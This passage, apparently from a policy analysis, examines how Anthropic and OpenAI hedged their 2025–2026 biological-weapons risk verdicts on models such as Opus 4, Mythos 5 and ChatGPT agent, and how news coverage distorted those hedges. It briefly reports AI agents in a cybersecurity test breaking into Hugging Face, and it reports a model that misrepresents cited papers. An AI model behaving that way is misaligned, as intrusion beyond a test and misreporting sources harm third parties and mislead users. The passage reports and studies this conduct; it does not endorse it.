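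A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had redefined ASL levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level. The outlet also corrected its article to acknowledge that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, although the main page didn't highlight it.

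Each side is partly right. Anthropic had replaced the promise seven months before Opus 4 appeared, through a process that required its board's approval, so it didn't break a rule that was in force. But it had not done what it had originally promised to do by then, and a reader of the version history could easily have missed the change. The capability thresholds do explain how Anthropic could rule out a need for ASL-4, since a company can judge that a model is below a level before designing the safeguards for that level.

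If the 2023 promise had still applied, the precautionary verdict would have made this dispute much harder to settle, though it didn't cause the dispute and Anthropic's recorded replies don't rely on it. A critic could have said that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 because it was using ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic could have replied that it hadn't, because it had never found that Opus 4 had the capability. A company can avoid this problem by tying its promises to the protections it applies, whatever its reason for applying them, since outsiders can see when it does so.

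### Caution at the company's discretion

OpenAI's opposite treatment of o3 and GPT-5 shows how much room its framework left for judging how much doubt is enough. A company with such discretion could cite doubt when its safeguards are ready and the announcement looks responsible, and overlook it when the safeguards would delay a product. Perrigo pointed out that in May 2025 Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying with its policy, and faced no outside penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

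The 2025 verdicts fit this suspicion, but they fit equally well with the more innocent explanation that the companies prepared early. Anthropic had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next most advanced model in any case, and OpenAI had been building safeguards for months. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic was trying to be "proactively prepared" because it didn't want to affect customers. A company would announce a precautionary verdict when its safeguards were ready, whether it had prepared early or waited for a convenient moment.

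A better test is a case in which the safeguards were not ready. When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. It later said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. OpenAI therefore declared its doubt even though doing so meant delays. However, the company was under unusual scrutiny, because agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company has faced a comparable test over the lower biological threshold, where both had prepared safeguards before they announced their doubts.

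## "Less clear" and "some uncertainty": confidence words without a scale

From May 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic placed one leading model after another below its upper threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons, but it later sounded less sure of that conclusion. With Opus 4, it ruled out a need for the next level of protection. Thirteen months later, it called its judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones. It gave no probability or other scale for reading such phrases.

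| Model | Test at the upper threshold | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes | ruled out |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "significantly help threat actors" | "not yet at the level of capability" |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | "much less clear" than for previous models |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | same as Mythos 5 | "We have determined" that it does not cross |
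| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | same as Mythos 5 | "some uncertainty" in the summary, "We have determined" in the findings |

### Opus 4.6: two kinds of doubt

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. It rates the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Part of this uncertainty was about the threat itself and would have remained even if Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 more thoroughly. The company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to someone developing a novel weapon, and it found the threat "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations".

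The model already outscored people on several automated tests. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, it scored 0.603, while people with PhDs averaged 0.14. The case for placing it below the threshold came mostly from studies with human participants. In the virology trial, protocols written with the model had far too many critical failures to raise concern, although Anthropic reported the average number of failures as 5.6 in the Risk Report and 6.6 in the system card. Expert testers found the model a useful "force multiplier" for research, but it did not consistently produce original ideas.

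Anthropic worded this verdict in two ways. It wrote in the summary that Opus 4.6 was not yet able to "provide uplift" to well-resourced actors making novel weapons, and in the detailed section that the model was unable to provide "substantial and catastrophically consequential uplift". The second claim is much easier to defend, because a model that is a force multiplier for research must give experts some uplift.

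### Mythos 5: near the border

Anthropic published the system card for its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk chapter, this was the first model the company evaluated under its February policy, which puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk. This leaves more room for statements of degree. In May, Anthropic rewrote the upper threshold, and in June it applied the new version to Mythos 5.

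Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model "near the border" and thought it might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

The strongest sign of a crossing came from the crop disease exercise, which Anthropic ran for Mythos 5 with six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist. In three teams the biologist was a plant disease specialist, and in the other three a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three plant disease teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the plant disease specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

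Six teams are weak evidence for that conclusion. If both kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also used the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The result still makes a very large remaining advantage less likely, which is informative about a threshold defined by scarce expertise.

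In another test, Mythos 5 had to predict which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Earlier models often did worse when given potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic saw as a sign of better scientific judgment.

Anthropic weighed these results against two weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It sometimes detected a flaw in a user's plan and carried out the plan anyway, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. In one trial, five teams of three people used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

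### How a model can help significantly and still fall short

In the summary of the same card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with the verdict because the threshold now requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist across the whole process, from design to release. Even so, the wording sounds like a description of a model above the threshold.

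Suppose, for illustration, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of developing a novel weapon alone and a 20% chance if it recruits the right specialist. With the model instead of the specialist, the team's chance is 8%. The model has made the team four times as likely to succeed, which is significant help by ordinary standards. But the team would still do far better with the specialist, so the model hasn't replaced that person.

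The same model would probably have crossed the threshold under the February definition, which required significant help instead of substitution. Anthropic's sentence about significant uplift would then have come close to an admission that it had. But the old definition also required weapons with potential damage "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the sentence doesn't specify how destructive the weapons would be.

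The new definition has the advantage that an exercise comparing generalists with specialists can test it fairly directly. Nothing in the card shows that Anthropic changed the definition to keep Mythos 5 below it. But the change came only a month before the verdict, and it makes "less clear than with previous models" hard to interpret, because Anthropic had judged those models against a threshold that was easier to cross. The comparison therefore probably understates how much closer Mythos 5 had come to what Anthropic was worried about in February.

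### What a comparison leaves out

"Less clear" indicates that a developer's confidence has fallen, but not how confident it still is. Suppose two developers each assess three models in a row. The first developer's confidence that its model is below the threshold falls from 99% to 97% to 95%, while the second's falls from 90% to 70% to 52%. Both could truthfully describe each later judgment as less clear than the last, though the first developer is still nearly certain and the second is close to 50-50.

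A reader also can't add up successive drops in confidence, because the size of each is unknown. If a developer calls each of three judgments "less clear" than the one before, the reader learns only that the last is the least certain. "Much less clear" suggests a larger drop, but the reader still doesn't know how confident the developer was to begin with.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, and it rates the quality of the evidence separately. AI developers could do both. Rating the evidence matters because further tests are much more likely to change a 70% judgment made after hardly any testing than one made after thorough testing. Any such figure for biological weapons would be rough, but even a range as wide as 60–80% would be more informative than "less clear".

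### Opus 5: a firm verdict that depends on a doubtful one

Anthropic dropped the hedge in July 2026, writing, "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." Its main reason was that it considered Mythos 5 stronger in this domain and had already placed that model below the threshold. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, with no expert testing or uplift trials.

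Those tests didn't show that Opus 5 was weaker. It matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which viral shells would assemble and did slightly better at designing RNA sequences. It fell behind on most measures only when both models could study earlier graded attempts at the RNA task.

Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence, including a protein-design project with a 24-hour limit and a $10,000 budget. The model had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are little evidence for ranking two models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run such experiments at scale.

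Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't remove the uncertainty in the Mythos 5 verdict. Someone who is 70% sure that Mythos 5 is below the threshold, and certain that Opus 5 is weaker, should be at least 70% sure that Opus 5 is below it too. How much more than 70% depends on how much weaker Opus 5 is, which three runs can't show. The wording "We have determined" doesn't indicate that confidence in the Opus 5 verdict depends on the size of that gap.

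The ranking also affected safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 only the level of protection it had given Opus 4.8, an earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Opus 5 now takes over when Fable 5's filters block a biology question. If Opus 5 were about as useful to an attacker as Mythos 5, sending it the question would protect much less against misuse.

### Is "some uncertainty" more confident than "much less clear"?

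In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but it expressed its confidence in three ways. In the executive summary, it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". In the findings, it wrote that it had "determined" this. In the conclusions, it wrote that a problem with its testing "modestly" reduced its confidence. Expert testers had used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final one's. The tests may therefore have understated Mythos 5.1's capabilities.

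Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether Anthropic was more confident about Mythos 5.1 than about Mythos 5. "Much less clear" compares Mythos 5 with its predecessors, while "some uncertainty," from the September verdict on Mythos 5.1, makes no comparison. Suppose "some uncertainty" means 80% confidence. Anthropic was then less confident about Mythos 5.1 than about Mythos 5 if its confidence had fallen from 99% for earlier models to 90% for Mythos 5, but more confident if it had fallen from 95% to 60%.

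The rest of the card sounds more confident. Anthropic's verdict no longer placed the model near the border, and its list of disqualifying weaknesses grew from two to four. The two new ones are that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresents the findings of papers it cites, and that it gives unhedged estimates and laboratory plans that ignore stated limits on space or staff. In June, the specialists had lost to two generalist teams in the crop disease exercise. When Anthropic repeated it with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead.

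But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5, which was already near the border, so the newer model should be closer to it. There was also less evidence from human participants, since the evaluations listed for Mythos 5.1 don't include a scenario trial like the one in June. On balance, the September wording conveys more confidence than the June wording, though the evidence supports about the same amount.

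### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic's ratings of the overall risk from each kind of weapon have the same problem. In February it rated the risk from novel weapons as low. In June it kept that rating, even though it described the risk as "higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". An article carried by Webull reports that the August Risk Report still rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

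The label for known weapons did change, and Anthropic did not explain why. It was "very low but not negligible" in February and, according to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, again for Mythos Preview in April. In the June card it became "low but still not negligible", although Anthropic described its analysis as "very similar" to February's. The missing "very" may be a slip, but Anthropic does treat the distinction as meaningful. On 25 June it corrected the same card's summary, which had called the risk from misaligned AI "low" instead of "very low".

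The August report also covered "Model 2", which outsiders can't use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Greater general capability doesn't prove greater ability in biology, but Mythos 5 was already near the border, so a reader would want a separate verdict on Model 2. Webull relays only that Anthropic stopped short of saying its models could replace the scarce experts.

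### Protections without a crossing

In February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to cover novel weapons. It worried that doing so would obstruct useful research, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would be worth the downsides for society. Four months later it accepted many of those downsides, even though it had concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold.

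Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new filters on biology, and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted users. It later wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". A less capable model answered those questions instead. The company preferred this to delaying Fable 5 for weeks or months while it built more precise filters. On 7 August it announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help with laboratory results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, Opus 5, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

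These measures are better evidence of Anthropic's level of concern than the phrase "much less clear", because blocking nearly a whole science has a visible downside. They were also poorly suited to stopping the most dangerous actors. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected abilities through a determined attempt, such as stealing the model, but did not believe that such states were prioritising this.

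Filters also protect only the places where they run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the older biological filters did not cover conversations with contractors. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, but conceded that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

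### Does an end-to-end threshold favour "not crossed"?

The Mythos 5 verdict prompted a more general objection in June 2026. CB-2 describes an end state in which a team with the model can design, test, formulate and release a novel weapon. A developer needs evidence about every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Because nobody can ethically test the whole process, some step will always be uncertain, and a developer can always call evidence of danger suggestive but insufficient. This biases verdicts toward finding that the threshold hasn't been crossed, even when developers act in good faith.

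Suppose a process has five steps and a developer is 80% sure that the model can handle each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can handle all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer would reasonably answer "probably not crossed" while believing that the model can probably handle each step.

This is correct up to a point. If a weapon needs all five steps, a model that fails at one of them can't replace the expert who performs it. The chances of success at each step are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that is good at one step tends to be good at others, and this raises the combined chance. The objection is stronger where missing evidence is treated as a weakness in the model. When Anthropic explained why Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold, it listed its own inability to check whether the biological designs would work among the model's weaknesses. That is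 a limit on what Anthropic knows, and the designs might have been good.

The proposed remedy would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck that a developer can measure. One level might depend on how much time a model saves, another on how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to the protections each level triggers. In the June crop disease exercise, teams did in two working days what graders thought would take about 72 days without AI. A rule requiring extra filters after a tenfold time saving would have applied immediately, and Anthropic would have had to justify not adding them.

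Warning levels would still be based on proxies, and somebody would have to choose the numbers. Every new model would reach a level set too low, as already happens on many of the older multiple-choice tests. But Anthropic is already imposing protections between its two thresholds at its own discretion. If it wrote down what triggers them, outsiders could predict its next decision and notice if it relaxed its standard. Google DeepMind's alert and tracked levels show that a developer can run such a system, though they are not organised around bottlenecks.

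### Too little evidence, or too much alarm?

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they criticized how few people the verdict depends on. They thought the expert testing might have involved fewer than ten specialists, with only three for chemistry. Those three disagreed sharply, so one more chemist could have changed the overall impression considerably.

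Anthropic also relied on the fact that no expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. This evidence is weaker than it sounds when the panel is small. If none of nine experts gives a model the top score, up to about 28% of all such experts could still give it that score, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The reviewers also estimated that human participants in the RNA design task had received two to ten times the resources the model had, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They further objected that no independent body had assessed the biology verdict, although Anthropic had brought in METR to test the model's ability to automate AI research. This second criticism seems more important, because a second opinion is most useful when confidence is low, and Anthropic had said it was less confident than usual in a verdict that depends largely on expert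 judgment.

Others could complain that Anthropic overstates the danger. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model as "(sometimes comically) broad". The June evidence gives such critics some support, because the expert testers who graded the model's catastrophic scenarios as largely feasible had also guided the model in writing them, and nobody tried to carry one out. A company can also benefit commercially from describing its product as dangerously powerful.

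However, the breadth of the filters doesn't show that the verdict was too alarmist. Anthropic attributed many of the blocked questions to imprecise filters, which it had deliberately made broad to release the model sooner. The August update allowed far more harmless questions, but Anthropic didn't change its assessment that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Whether that assessment is too high or too low depends mostly on whether the model's designs would work, which Anthropic hasn't tested.

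## How journalists restated the hedges

Most people learn of a biological risk verdict from a news story, without opening the system card. The journalist has to fit the verdict into a headline and a few sentences, usually with no room to define "High" or "ASL-3". Whether a change of wording matters depends on how readers interpret it. Psychologists have tested how people interpret other kinds of hedge, but none of the experiments described here used AI developers' phrases, so they can only suggest how people read those.

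### What readers take from a hedge

Readers often miss the numerical meanings that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the panel had in mind. "Very likely" officially means more than 90%, yet a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. "Very unlikely" means less than 10%, but volunteers who saw the phrase without numbers beside it gave a median estimate of 33%.

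Access to the definitions helped only a little. About 6% of the probability ranges given by volunteers without guidance fully agreed with the official ones, compared with about 14% among volunteers who could click to open the panel's table of definitions. Two other groups saw a numerical range printed next to each phrase, which cut the share of best estimates outside the official limits from 53% to 41%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the terms used by US intelligence agencies. In *Verbal probabilities*, they note that people often ignore such guidelines.

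Like the table, a developer's safety framework defines the threshold in a document that readers have to look up. If developers adopted a scale for phrases such as "less clear", they would probably have to print the numbers in the verdict itself. Budescu and colleagues also warn against attaching an uncertain word to a vague event. Two readers of "very unlikely" to undergo a "large abrupt transition" may disagree about the probability, or about what counts as large and abrupt. Readers can disagree in the same two ways when a company says it lacks "definitive evidence" of "meaningful" help.

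A hedge can also draw attention to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't, whatever the probability. *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025), a lecture on decades of research with Brun and others, describes an experiment with two forecasters. One thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other thought it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

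Teigen and Brun later devised a simple test of direction in which people continue a sentence with "because". People who read that a price rise is "possible" give reasons for a rise, while those who read that it is "not quite certain" give reasons against one. Direction also affects choices. People would try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain".

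By this test, the two main precautionary phrases probably point to opposite conclusions. "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices, because…" would naturally continue with worrying test results, while "We have no definitive evidence that the model helps novices, because…" would continue with the model's weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI could have used either phrase for the same evidence, and a journalist who shortens the verdict may keep only the conclusion it points to.

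Teigen also found that people tend to use "can" with extreme values. After seeing how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted, they often completed "the battery can last for … hours" with a figure that few batteries reached. Someone who reads that a model "can" help make a weapon may likewise imagine the most help it could give.

The closest evidence on headlines comes from health news. In four experiments published in 2017, Adams and colleagues asked people to rate or rank headlines by how strongly they implied that one thing causes another. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* reports that readers did not consistently distinguish statements that something "may" or "could" cause an effect from statements that the two are merely linked or associated. According to Fradera (2017), when the researchers stopped counting changes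 among these wordings as exaggeration, only a fifth of the news articles in an earlier study still counted as exaggerated.

"May" is therefore a weaker safeguard against misreading than a careful writer might hope, especially since people infer a cause even from "associated with" (Gershman and Ullman, 2023, *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*). But replacing "might" with "could" probably changes little for readers, so treating every such swap in AI coverage as a distortion would be pedantic. Replacing "might" with "can", or with a plain statement of fact, is more serious.

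### The GPT-4 study and Claude Opus 4

The articles compared here are a small, hand-picked sample, and several were chosen because their wording differs clearly from the original. They illustrate how a hedge can change but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Useful details to compare in each story are the type of person the model might help, the lack of proof, the company's precautionary reason for its decision, and the safeguards.

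OpenAI summarised its January 2024 study as finding "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Semafor's headline was that GPT-4 "only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon". "Slightly" is a fair translation of "mild", and "only" plays down the risk as "at most" does. But OpenAI graded written answers, not the creation of a weapon. The headline also omits that the participants were experts and students, and that it was uncertain whether the effect was real. The study was not a verdict on a new release, so there was no precaution or safeguard to report.

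Perrigo included all four elements in his TIME article on Claude Opus 4. He opened by writing that the newest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons", and later explained that Anthropic wasn't certain of this but hadn't ruled it out. He also reported that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, the safeguards weren't meant to block every biological weapon that might cause deaths, only "the most pernicious" misuses, such as those that could start a pandemic.

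Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, wrote for TechRepublic that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed the company's threshold". Anthropic had written that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed. Crouse's wording is true in one sense, but it gives the impression that Anthropic had found the model to be below the threshold. Crouse added that Anthropic couldn't rule out the higher level of risk, and "Future-Proofs" in the headline conveys the precaution well. The story doesn't mention novices, so readers can't tell whom Anthropic was worried about.

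Over several retellings in June 2025, journalists dropped the point that Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, that models at ASL-3 "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and could do serious harm, for example by helping someone develop weapons or by automating AI research. This was already too strong, because Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 met a threshold. SiliconANGLE then applied the description of the level to the model itself, writing in *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025) that the designation "means Claude Opus 4 is powerful enough" to potentially be used to create bioweapons or automate AI research. Dataconomy wrote that the model "possesses sufficient power" to potentially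 do so.

The similar wording suggests that the later writers were paraphrasing earlier coverage rather than Anthropic's announcement, although SiliconANGLE credits only Axios, and for a different part of the story. Each change is small, but together they turn Anthropic's doubt about one ability into a finding about two. The second ability, automating AI research, was not the reason for Anthropic's decision.

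### OpenAI's forecast of June 2025

OpenAI's forecast that upcoming models would reach the High level in biology was hard for journalists to report because it was about the future and depended on the company's own definition of "novice".

Axios restated OpenAI's forecast well. Under the label "Reality check", it explained that OpenAI was concerned that models "without mitigations" would soon help inexperienced people, and wasn't necessarily predicting new types of bioweapon. This separated the lower threshold from the upper one and made clear that the forecast was about models without safeguards. Axios also noted that OpenAI had given no exact date. But in its headline it called the models "imminent", which was more definite than OpenAI had been.

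Journalists restated "novice" less accurately. OpenAI's framework uses the word for someone with a basic relevant technical background. Axios wrote of people "without a background in biology". Nolan's June story variously describes people with "no scientific background", "little to no scientific expertise" and "limited scientific knowledge". ZME Science's *Can you help me create bioweapons?* described "amateurs with no formal training". Someone who has taken university biology is much closer to being able to produce a pathogen than someone who has never used a pipette, so a model that enables the first person to do it may leave the second still far from able to. Readers of these stories would have pictured a more capable model than OpenAI had forecast, and far more people able to misuse it.

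ZME Science restated OpenAI's forecast as a present capability. After reporting that OpenAI expected its next generation of models to reach the High capability level, it wrote that the company was "basically acknowledging" that AI "can help" amateurs create dangerous bioweapons, which OpenAI expected to see only later. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* preserved the forecast with the words "next" and "may."

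Fortune wrongly called OpenAI's High tier the company's "highest risk tier". High is the second highest, below Critical.

The subject of a quotation also shifted as news outlets reused it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that 99% performance wouldn't be enough and that "near perfection" was needed, referring to systems that detect and stop harmful use. Fortune put the quotation after a sentence about misuse of medical capabilities, and an earlier sentence in its article says Heidecke called for "highly accurate testing systems". SiliconANGLE later put it after a sentence about testing models thoroughly before release. OpenAI was trying to build a near-perfect filter, which is a very different goal from a near-perfect test, and it concedes in its system cards that it has nothing close to such a test.

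### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence but decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High anyway. Nolan (2025) wrote in the Fortune story *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Further down, Nolan also reported the lack of definitive evidence, the "precautionary approach" and safeguards including refusals, expert review of flagged requests and monitoring.

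The article therefore contains all four elements, but its beginning contradicts its end, because OpenAI had only decided to treat the model as High. A reader who stopped after the headline and the first few sentences would have learned only the stronger claim.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept the important word "treating" but dropped OpenAI's caveat about evidence. It reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had used those words to describe what it had no definitive evidence for. Semafor's "potentially" keeps some doubt, but readers can't tell from it that OpenAI had looked for proof and not found it.

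IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures to Prevent Abuse* included a caveat about missing evidence but changed what was unproven. It said there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, but that testing had "revealed it could assist non-experts" in harmful actions. OpenAI's doubt was about whether the model could help a novice, whereas this caveat was about whether anyone had already used it to hurt people. The rewritten sentence is more alarming than one with no caveat, since it presents the unproven ability as a test result and reassures readers about past harm instead.

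Five months later, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) left out the doubt entirely. It said that OpenAI had warned about bioweapons in June and then released ChatGPT agent, which "did indeed rate 'high'". The omission is understandable in a one-line reminder, and OpenAI had assigned that label. But "did indeed" implies that the June forecast was confirmed, which is true only if a precautionary label counts as confirmation. The story correctly placed High second on OpenAI's scale.

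### Claude Fable 5

The 2026 example comes from September coverage of Fable 5's safeguards, three months after the model's release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had broken the company's rules, explained why it had restricted the model. According to the report, tests had clearly shown that Anthropic's 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research. For current models "the evidence is no longer certain", so Anthropic had added stronger safeguards "out of an abundance of caution".

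Volz restated this for the New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, with two changes. He wrote that the older models were "not yet able to meaningfully assist" with dangerous biological research, without mentioning a sophisticated user. A reader would conclude that Anthropic had cleared Opus 4 of giving meaningful help to anyone, although the company had protected that model because it couldn't rule out such help to novices. Volz also wrote that current models' greater ability to complete complex research "spurred" the tighter safeguards. Anthropic did describe its models as more capable, but the reason it gave for the safeguards was that it could no longer be sure the models were safe.

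McPhillips made the second change too, in the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. She linked the potential for misuse to more capable models and quoted Anthropic on Fable 5's "stronger safeguards", but left out the uncertainty and the precaution. Both journalists were writing about something else, and a sentence of background rarely has room to explain a burden of proof. Such omissions are also how later coverage comes to present a precautionary verdict as established fact.

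Some biological verdicts reached few readers, with or without their hedges. The Next Web reported that most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report led with its rating of the risk from misaligned AI. The Next Web considered the report's section on chemical and biological weapons more serious.

The table compares nine of these stories. For the June 2025 forecast, "missing proof" refers to whether the writer made clear that no model had yet reached High.

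| Story | Type of person | Missing proof | Precaution | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, Opus 4 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Crouse, Opus 4 | omitted | partly kept | kept | kept |
| SiliconANGLE, Opus 4 | omitted | omitted | omitted | kept |
| Axios, June forecast | changed | kept | kept | kept |
| Nolan, June forecast | changed | kept | kept | kept |
| Nolan, ChatGPT agent | kept | kept, but contradicted | kept | kept |
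| Semafor, ChatGPT agent | kept | omitted | partly kept | kept |
| Volz, Anthropic's 2026 models | omitted | omitted | omitted | kept |
| McPhillips, Fable 5 | omitted | omitted | omitted | kept |

All nine accounts mention the safeguards, which were often the news and are easier to describe than a doubt. The most serious omission is that the companies lacked proof of danger. Readers who aren't told this will naturally assume that a company added protections because it had found a danger.

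### The misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's misuse report, published on 10 September 2026, created a different problem for journalists. Its biology section covered what users had done rather than what a model could do, and the doubt was about the users' intentions. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". One involved a grant application for work at a military research institute on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Of the other four, one concerned bird flu, one concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two concerned venoms and toxins.

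All of this work could also have medical uses. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and withheld their names, institutions and countries. It treated the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states were evading its access rules to do sensitive work, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons development* kept this hedge throughout. Its first sentence described research that "could potentially aid" weapons development, and it said that Anthropic wasn't alleging an intent to harm. The headlines by Volz and McPhillips also used "possible", as did CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported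 biological weapons* (2026) used "could have".

Four other outlets left the hedge out of their headlines:

- Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* repeated the claim in its opening paragraphs. It quoted Anthropic's refusal to assert intent in the last one.
- Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to Develop Biological Weapons*, had a summary with "possibly" in it.
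- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, had a summary about "potentially dangerous biological research".
- Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* opened by stating that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

Developing a weapon requires a purpose, so the Examiner's sentence amounts to an accusation against working scientists that Anthropic had expressly declined to make. Fox Business's change from "might" to "could" adds no such accusation. Engadget's version may be nearly as misleading in practice, since many readers will never reach the last paragraph.

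Even careful stories were misleading in places. Volz wrote that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, but his first sentence called the cases "potential plots", and a plot is a plan to do harm. McPhillips reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts in 30 days "with potentially concerning activity", but Anthropic had written that most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for misuse. Her account of the biology cases also quoted the line "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which comes from Anthropic's section on cyberattacks. The biology section describes trained scientists, and Anthropic estimated that Claude's help to the bird flu researcher was limited and mostly clerical.

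Fox Business, Volz, McPhillips and ABC News all used the word "blocked" in their headlines, which overstates how well the safeguards worked. Even a headline that was careful about the scientists' intentions could therefore give Anthropic too much credit. Anthropic's filters blocked the original chikungunya request, but the operator of the platform behind it returned within days, and Claude later helped edit material from the same research. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects ran largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned the accounts afterwards.

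### How far the companies invited these readings

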